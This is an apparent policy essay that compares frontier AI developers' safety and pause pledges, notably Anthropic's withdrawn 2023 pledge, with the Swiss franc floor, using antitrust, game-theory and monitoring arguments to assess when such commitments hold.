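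A direct offer might be illegal. Antitrust law generally bars competitors from agreeing to hold back products, though each may decide to do so alone. On 18 September chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to such an agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). The pauses so far look more like separate decisions, since OpenAI and Anthropic stopped different work at different times and publicly disagreed in August about whether to stop at all. The suit may still discourage companies from discussing a joint pause, the kind least likely to put any of them at a competitive disadvantage.

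Amodei has asked the government for a narrow waiver to allow safety talks. Altman thought safety work didn't need to wait for one. Hammond suggested using the Defense Production Act, which lets the government sponsor agreements between companies and protect them from antitrust claims. He wanted such an agreement to cover shared security practices, outside testing and coordinated delays. In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance could clarify which safety talks are lawful, but companies would probably want firmer protection before agreeing on when to train a model.

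Governments have so far offered a forum with few obligations. On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and the sharing of alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines and no common limits on risk, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Even if OpenAI and Anthropic kept these promises, they would therefore still face competitors that had not made them.

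In August Senator Bernie Sanders wrote to Altman, Amodei and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, quoting each company's pledge to stop and telling them to keep it. He quoted Anthropic's 2023 pledge, which the company had withdrawn six months earlier. He warned that senators would act if the companies did not.

On 18 November a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The organisers accused it of racing to build the self-improving AI it warned about, and cited its decision in February to drop its promise to pause alone. The signers included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). Within a week the organisers had counted more than 1,000 signatures. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November,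 after an initial public offering that raised 81 billion dollars, the largest on record.

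## Whether pledges that depend on rivals fail as the Swiss floor did

Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause in February 2026, yet delayed its next model in November. The Swiss National Bank also kept buying foreign currency after it gave up the floor. Each still did some of what it had promised, but nobody could count on it to keep doing so when that became harder.

The table compares the floor with Anthropic's 2023 promise, the clearest unilateral pledge that a frontier developer has made and then withdrawn.

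| Question | Swiss floor | Anthropic's promise to pause |
|---|---|---|
| Who set the cost of keeping it? | Largely the European Central Bank and investors | Largely competitors |
| Could the promiser pay? | Yes, by creating francs | For months, but probably not for years |
| Could outsiders see a breach at once? | Yes | Rarely |
| Did doubts raise the cost? | Yes, because doubters bought francs | Only through competitors' decisions |
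| What did leaving cost? | A large loss on foreign currency, and some trust | Some trust |
| Had the promiser stated exit terms? | No | Yes, but it left by amending the policy instead |

### Costs that other people set

The Swiss franc floor and an AI developer's pledge to pause are most alike in that outsiders could make them harder to keep. Each promise bound only its maker, but the European Central Bank could put pressure on the floor, and competitors could put pressure on a pause. Neither promise limited how much its maker might have to give up to keep it.

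Part of the cost of the floor came from within Switzerland, however. In April 2015 Jordan told shareholders that foreign investors were not solely responsible for the strong franc. Switzerland earns more abroad than it spends there, and before the financial crisis Swiss investors put much of the surplus into foreign assets. Afterwards they kept more of it at home and brought some older investments back. Swiss interest rates had traditionally been lower than foreign rates, but most of that gap had closed, which made francs more attractive to everyone. The bank could have restored some of the gap earlier.

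The loss Anthropic expected from a pause also depended partly on the company itself. Competitors affect how much a company loses in each month of a pause, but the length of the pause depends on how soon the company has its safeguards ready. Anthropic thought that protection against state-backed hackers might take years. If the safeguards had taken six weeks, the same competitors would have been much less of a problem.

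The evidence that keeping the commitment would be harmful also differs. The Swiss National Bank abandoned its floor after its currency purchases had jumped, whereas Anthropic dropped its pledge because it expected a pause to be ruinous. The nearest thing to a test came in August 2026, when OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks while Anthropic carried on. OpenAI survived this comfortably, but a short, partial pause is weak evidence of what would happen in one that lasts for years.

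A long pause would also use up a developer's lead over its competitors. The Swiss National Bank could create francs, but a developer cannot create a lead, so its position is more like that of a central bank with limited reserves. The lead may last longer than it seems, because a follower learns partly by copying the leader. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leading country and a follower that is six months behind. It assumes that the follower would need 12 months to catch a leader that stopped, which implies that the follower initially gets 81% of its progress from the leader's work. If companies copy one another to a similar degree, a three-month lead would survive a pause of more than three months.

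AI pledges look more fragile than the floor in one respect, because Anthropic lost less by leaving its pledge than the Swiss National Bank did by ending the floor. The bank's euros all lost value against the franc when the floor ended. Anthropic lost some trust, but it also freed itself from the losses a future pause would bring, and nine months later it raised a record sum from investors.

The threat of lost trust may weaken further as the stakes grow. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could convince other countries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. One way is to make a public promise that would be embarrassing to break, which scholars of international relations call tying hands. But the embarrassment has to outweigh what a country could gain by breaking its word once it has the technology, and that gain could be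 enormous. Patell and Guest add that a country's aims may change along with its leaders or its power. The same reasoning applies to companies. If a scandal would cost a developer $5 billion, it deters a breach worth $3 billion but not one worth $30 billion.

### Doubts without speculators

People who doubt an AI company's pledge cannot attack it as investors attacked the Swiss floor. They can turn down the company's job offers or take their business elsewhere, which reduces what the company gains from the pledge but does not make a pause longer or more expensive. A pledge can therefore last for years even if few people believe it, as long as it never requires a pause. Anthropic's lasted 29 months without requiring one.

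The lack of speculators also leaves outsiders with less information. Option prices gave a daily, though disputed, estimate of how likely the floor was to hold, and there is no comparable price for a safety pledge. Outsiders cannot watch safety work as they could watch the exchange rate, so a company can avoid embarrassment by breaking its pledge quietly, for example by loosening its definition of an adequate safeguard.

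Rival companies are the closest equivalent to speculators. A company that doubts a rival's promise to pause has more reason to keep going, and if it does, the rival loses more by pausing. This happens more slowly than a run on a currency, since a company cannot change its training plans in an afternoon. But doubt could still cause the failure of a pledge that would have held if rivals had believed it.

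### A commitment that may never apply

Unlike a unilateral pledge, which fails when its maker breaks it, a pledge that depends on competitors can fail even if its maker never breaks it, because its conditions may never be met. One of Anthropic's commitments, for example, applies only if there is strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model has contained the risk of catastrophe.

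Suppose a developer has four such competitors. Each has an 80% chance of being safe, and a safe one has a 70% chance of being able to prove it, so the chance that a given competitor is both is 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. If the four are independent, the chance that all of them qualify is 0.56⁴, or about 10%. In the other 90% of cases, the developer can carry on without breaking its pledge.

All four competitors would be safe about 41% of the time. In roughly three-quarters of those cases, the commitment would still not apply, because at least one competitor could not prove it was safe. The next table changes one assumption at a time.

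| Assumption | Chance that all competitors qualify |
|---|---|
| Four competitors, 0.8 safe, 0.7 able to prove it | 10% |
| Each is safe with a probability of 0.95 | 20% |
| Two competitors instead of four | 31% |
| Each safe one can prove it with a probability of 0.95 | 33% |

With these numbers, better proof helps more than better safety. It is also pessimistic to assume that the companies succeed or fail independently, because they use similar methods and may hire the same evaluators. If they always succeeded or failed together, all four would qualify 56% of the time.

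Conditions of this kind can also be circular. If five developers each promise to be careful once the other four have shown that they are careful, none has to go first, and all five could race indefinitely without breaking their promises. Anthropic hopes that developers will invest in "legible demonstrations" of safety, which could start the process. It intends to do so itself, but its contingent commitments do not require it.

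So to judge these commitments, it would be more useful to ask how often their conditions have applied, and who could have known, than to count broken promises.

### When restraint pays

Whether a unilateral pledge is worth making depends on how competitors would respond. Suppose two developers each choose between restraint and racing, without knowing the other's choice. The table shows one developer's payoffs in invented units, and the other's mirror them.

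| | Competitor restrains itself | Competitor races |
|---|---|---|
| Developer restrains itself | 4 | 0 |
| Developer races | 3 | 2 |

If the developer thinks its competitor will hold back with probability *q*, it expects 4*q* from restraint and 3*q* + 2(1 − *q*), or 2 + *q*, from racing. Restraint is therefore better when *q* is above two thirds. This is an assurance game, in which each side wants to hold back as long as it is confident enough that the other will.

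In an assurance game, a developer can gain from making a believable pledge because it can persuade a competitor to hold back too. If the competitor sees a 60% chance that the developer will hold back, its expected payoff is 2.4 from holding back and 2.6 from racing, so it races. If a pledge raises its estimate to 80%, the payoffs become 3.2 and 2.8, so it holds back, and both get 4 if the pledge is kept. A loss of confidence has the opposite effect and is the closest equivalent to a run on a pledge.

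If the payoff for racing alone rises from 3 to 5, racing is worth 5*q* + 2(1 − *q*), or 2 + 3*q*, which is more than the 4*q* from holding back for any possible *q*. The developer does better by racing whatever it believes, although both would get 4 by holding back and only 2 by racing. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and in a single round a company that kept a unilateral pledge would get nothing while its competitor got 5.

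Fudenberg and Koh (2026) recall in *Racing to Ruin* that in January 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, was asked whether he would favour a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. He replied, "I think so," and Amodei agreed. Fudenberg and Koh take this to suggest that each company would slow down only if its competitors did. But a company in a prisoner's dilemma would give the same answer, since it also prefers everyone pausing to everyone racing, so these replies do not settle which game the companies are in. A better test would be to ask whether a company would pause if its competitor had already paused and could not stop it from racing ahead.

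OpenAI had just failed to contain its own models when it paused. Anthropic kept working during the pause, but this may not indicate a prisoner's dilemma, because it does not show what Anthropic would have done if it had seen the same danger in its own models.

The chance of disaster can change which outcomes are stable. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) gives figures for a race between two companies. If both always take precautions, they earn 59 each. If only one does, it earns 5.4 and the careless one earns 121.6, unless a disaster wipes out the careless one's winnings. Two careless companies earn 68 each, with the same exception. Carelessness is the only stable outcome if the chance of disaster is below about 51%, and caution is the only stable outcome if it is above about 92%. Between those thresholds, both companies may be careful or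 both careless, depending on what each expects of the other. The lower threshold is that high because being careless alone earns about twice as much as shared caution, and the upper one because a careful company earns so little against a careless one.

### Repetition, inspection and penalties

Developers train one model after another, so a company that races on one model may face a less cooperative competitor on the next. Suppose that two developers play the prisoner's dilemma every year, and that each holds back until the other races, then races every year after that. A company that races first gets 5 instead of 4 that year, but 2 instead of 4 in every later year. It does at least as well by holding back if it values a payoff next year at least a third as much as the same payoff this year.

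If the competitor needs an extra year to notice, the racing company gains 1 in each of two years before its losses begin. For keeping the pledge to be worthwhile, the company must then value each year at least about 58% as much as the one before. If a two-year lead would decide the contest, there are no later rounds in which the company could lose, so repetition helps least when companies think the race is nearly over.

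A more detailed model gives a similar result about delay. In Fudenberg and Koh (2026), *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, two companies choose how fast to develop while safety research advances at a steady rate. If the more advanced company gets ahead of safety research, a disaster can strike at any time and permanently end both companies' profits. Three outcomes are possible:

- If the danger is low, neither company will keep pace with safety research for long.
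- At intermediate levels of danger, both may race or both may hold back.
- If the danger is high enough, holding back is stable and unrestricted racing is not.

The boundaries depend on how much profit a company gains by racing. Suppose a company's profits rise by 2 for each unit of its own progress and fall by 1 for each unit of its competitor's, and safety research moves at half the maximum speed of development. Racing then adds half a unit of progress per period compared with keeping pace with safety. If both companies race, each gains half of 2 − 1, or 0.5 per period, so holding back can work once the danger reaches 0.5 per period. A company that races alone gains half of 2, or 1 per period, and unrestricted racing stops being stable once the danger exceeds that.

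In an example with a danger of 0.9, Fudenberg and Koh calculate that a leader earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit if it slows down until a racing competitor catches up, and 0.3448 if it races from the start. This 1.5% difference is enough to keep the leader racing. Under other expectations, the same slowdown would have led to lasting restraint by both.

The analysis then assumes that each company can hide a new model until release. A longer delay lets a company build a bigger lead before its competitor can respond, so at intermediate levels of danger, restraint survives only if the delay is short enough. An outside evaluator who reports on unreleased models would shorten the delay. This supports the case for the embedded evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI began to admit in 2026, provided competitors learn what the evaluators find.

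Faster information can also do harm. *Racing to Ruin*, by Fudenberg and Koh, assumes that stopping is permanent and finds that a company would often rather stop second, after confirming that its competitor has stopped. Better monitoring reduces what a company loses by waiting, and at moderate levels of trust it can remove the outcome in which both stop at once. That outcome returns only when detection becomes fast enough. If trust is low, both companies race until disaster strikes. Inspection therefore works best alongside an agreement on when everyone stops.

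Penalties change the payoffs. In the prisoner's dilemma above, a penalty of 2 for racing while the other side holds back would reduce the payoff from 5 to 3 and turn the game back into an assurance game. If inspectors catch only half of the breaches, the penalty has to be 4 to have the same average effect. Each side would still need to be confident that the other would hold back.

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) contains the closest model of a voluntary pledge with penalties. Two companies race for a prize, and a company that skips precautions moves faster but may lose everything in a disaster. With the paper's speeds and prizes and a 60% chance of disaster, the race is again a prisoner's dilemma. Two careful companies earn 51 each per round, and two careless ones expect about 31 each. A careless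 company facing a careful one expects about 61 and leaves its competitor with less than 1.

In Han and colleagues' model, each company may offer to promise safety before the race, but the promise counts only if both agree. A company that refuses can take risks without punishment. If a company promises and then cheats, its competitor or an outside institution can impose a penalty that slows it down. Successful strategies spread by imitation through a population of 100 players.

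Companies sometimes want to race even though they would all be better off if everyone were careful. At the lower end of the range where this is true, the winning strategy is to promise safety, keep the promise if the other company also promises, race if it refuses, and punish it if it promises and then cheats. But when punishment slows the punisher as much as the cheat, some companies make the promise and break it.

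This strategy resembles a pledge that depends on what rivals do and carries a penalty, but most AI pledges have no penalty. California's law adds one, but a developer can rewrite its framework before it would have to violate it, which the players in the model cannot do.

The model also makes enforcement look easier than it is. In it, each company can tell whether its partner took precautions in the previous round, and unsuccessful strategies die out over many races. Frontier developers can rarely observe one another so closely, and they are too few and have too little time to learn by repeated failure.

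### The case that the precedent misleads

A critic could object that the Swiss comparison leaves out the main reason for an AI pause, which is that a catastrophe caused by an uncontrolled model would hurt every developer, including the one that had raced ahead. Competitors therefore have a reason to match each other's restraint. No one in the currency market had such a reason, because the European Central Bank had little to lose if the floor broke and investors who bet against it stood to gain.

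The pledges also differ from the floor in how the benefit of keeping them changes. The Swiss National Bank concluded that the floor's cost was growing out of proportion to its benefit, whereas a pause becomes both more expensive and more valuable as AI models approach dangerous capabilities. The critic could add that OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down in 2026 when they thought the danger had grown, although nobody forced them to. Judging by the Swiss case alone, one would have expected them to give up restraint as it became more expensive.

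A shared danger does make restraint easier, but each company bears only part of the extra danger it creates and keeps most of the reward for arriving first. Gan (2026) tries to quantify this for three companies in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. If a common rule covers all three, one more month of delay is worthwhile if it reduces the accumulated danger by at least 0.25 percentage points, which just compensates for having to wait for the profits. A company acting alone requires a reduction of 8.3 points. Of the difference, 0.5 points arise because the company counts only a third of the danger it adds, and 7.5 because it wants to beat the others.

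In this example, the three companies race through the most dangerous period of development in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A rule common to all three stretches the period to 69 months and cuts the chance to 6%. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, not from measurements, and set the strength of competition so that the companies would race at the speed he had assumed. The example shows that companies could race despite a shared danger, but it isn't evidence that they are racing now.

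It also leaves open how competitors would respond to a company that slows down alone. With three evenly matched companies, a slight slowdown by one leads the others to slow down too if the prize for winning is worth more than three times what each company keeps regardless of who wins. If the prize is worth less than that, they speed up. In Gan's main example the prize is worth exactly three times that amount, but a larger slowdown does lead the others to slow down, though by less.

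So the critic is right that we cannot judge from the Swiss floor whether one company's pause would be futile, since that depends on a response Switzerland never had to consider. The floor is still a good guide to the narrower danger of making an open-ended promise that others can make harder to keep. The slowdowns of 2026 do not remove that danger, because they lasted for weeks or months, whereas Anthropic withdrew its pledge because it feared having to stop for years.

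### Which remedies carry over

Stating exit terms in advance is the part of currency-floor policy that best applies to AI safety pledges. If the Swiss National Bank had warned that its floor would end, investors could have profited at its expense. Nobody can make money that way from the news that a safety pledge will end in six months, so a developer can give notice. Anthropic's policy lets it publish a new version as late as the day that version takes effect. It could instead promise not to weaken a safeguard before a certain date, much as the Czech central bank did with its floor, and regularly extend that date.

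Outsiders also need to be able to check whether exit conditions have been met. A condition such as "We will reconsider if a competitor releases a model of this capability without these safeguards" is easier to verify than a belief about who is in the lead. Clear terms do not make a pause less burdensome, but they help people distinguish a planned exit from an excuse.

Reciprocal support would reduce the burden of keeping a pledge, provided it covers the policy that causes the pressure. Germany's central bank bought pounds in 1992 but kept the high interest rates that made investors sell them. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026, agreeing to four layers of safety controls and audits. The accord has a similar gap, since it contains no penalties and no limit on the speed of development. Basu (2026)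 summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

In Gan's racing example, safety rules lose part of their effect without a speed limit. Requiring every company to spend 25% of its computing power on safety, instead of 5%, cuts the chance of catastrophe only from 75% to 54%. The companies respond by raising the share they devote to more capable models from 50% to 75%, taking computing power away from serving customers. The audits could still make a later agreement on speed easier to check.

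Mutual restraint can also make safeguards cheaper. Anthropic recommends that developers protect their models against the strongest likely attackers that are not part of a credible safety regime, so members would not have to guard their model weights against one another. Each member that left would raise costs for the rest, as in the gold pool of the 1960s.

An agreement between countries may become harder to maintain with time. Both sides keep adding chips during a pause, so the longer it lasts, the less time a country that secretly resumed development would need to reach the frontier. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan calculates that the follower's catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start of a pause to less than six after two years. This leaves the other side less time to react, so it needs stricter and more expensive monitoring. In his example, the agreement is worth keeping for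 about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to nearly 32 months, while doubling it makes the agreement unworkable from the start. The figures depend on his assumptions, but the shrinking safety margin resembles the Swiss bank's growing euro holdings, which made the floor harder to keep the longer it lasted.

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways governments could monitor compliance with limits on research. Companies that want to coordinate without a government would first have to resolve their antitrust problem.

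Argentina's currency law bound only Argentina, so it made the peg harder to leave but no easier to keep. An AI safety law, by contrast, can bind every developer in a country. It then discourages developers from breaking the rules and also reduces what a careful company loses to domestic competitors. The White House was considering whether to give its accord legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Such a law would not bind foreign competitors, and a badly designed rule could be as hard to abandon as Argentina's peg.

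A single company could also sign a contract that gives an outsider the power to stop its work, which *Who Can Say No?* (2026) proposes as a step beyond disclosure. This would make it harder for the company to reinterpret its own thresholds. But it would not restrain competitors, so the outsider might hold the company to a pause it could not sustain.

Two of the Swiss National Bank's methods are of little use to AI developers. The bank could create unlimited francs, and developers have no comparable resource. They could copy its repeated promise of "utmost determination", but such a promise has little credibility without a public record of whether it is being kept, as the exchange rate was for the bank. A developer can provide such a record only by letting outsiders inspect its work.
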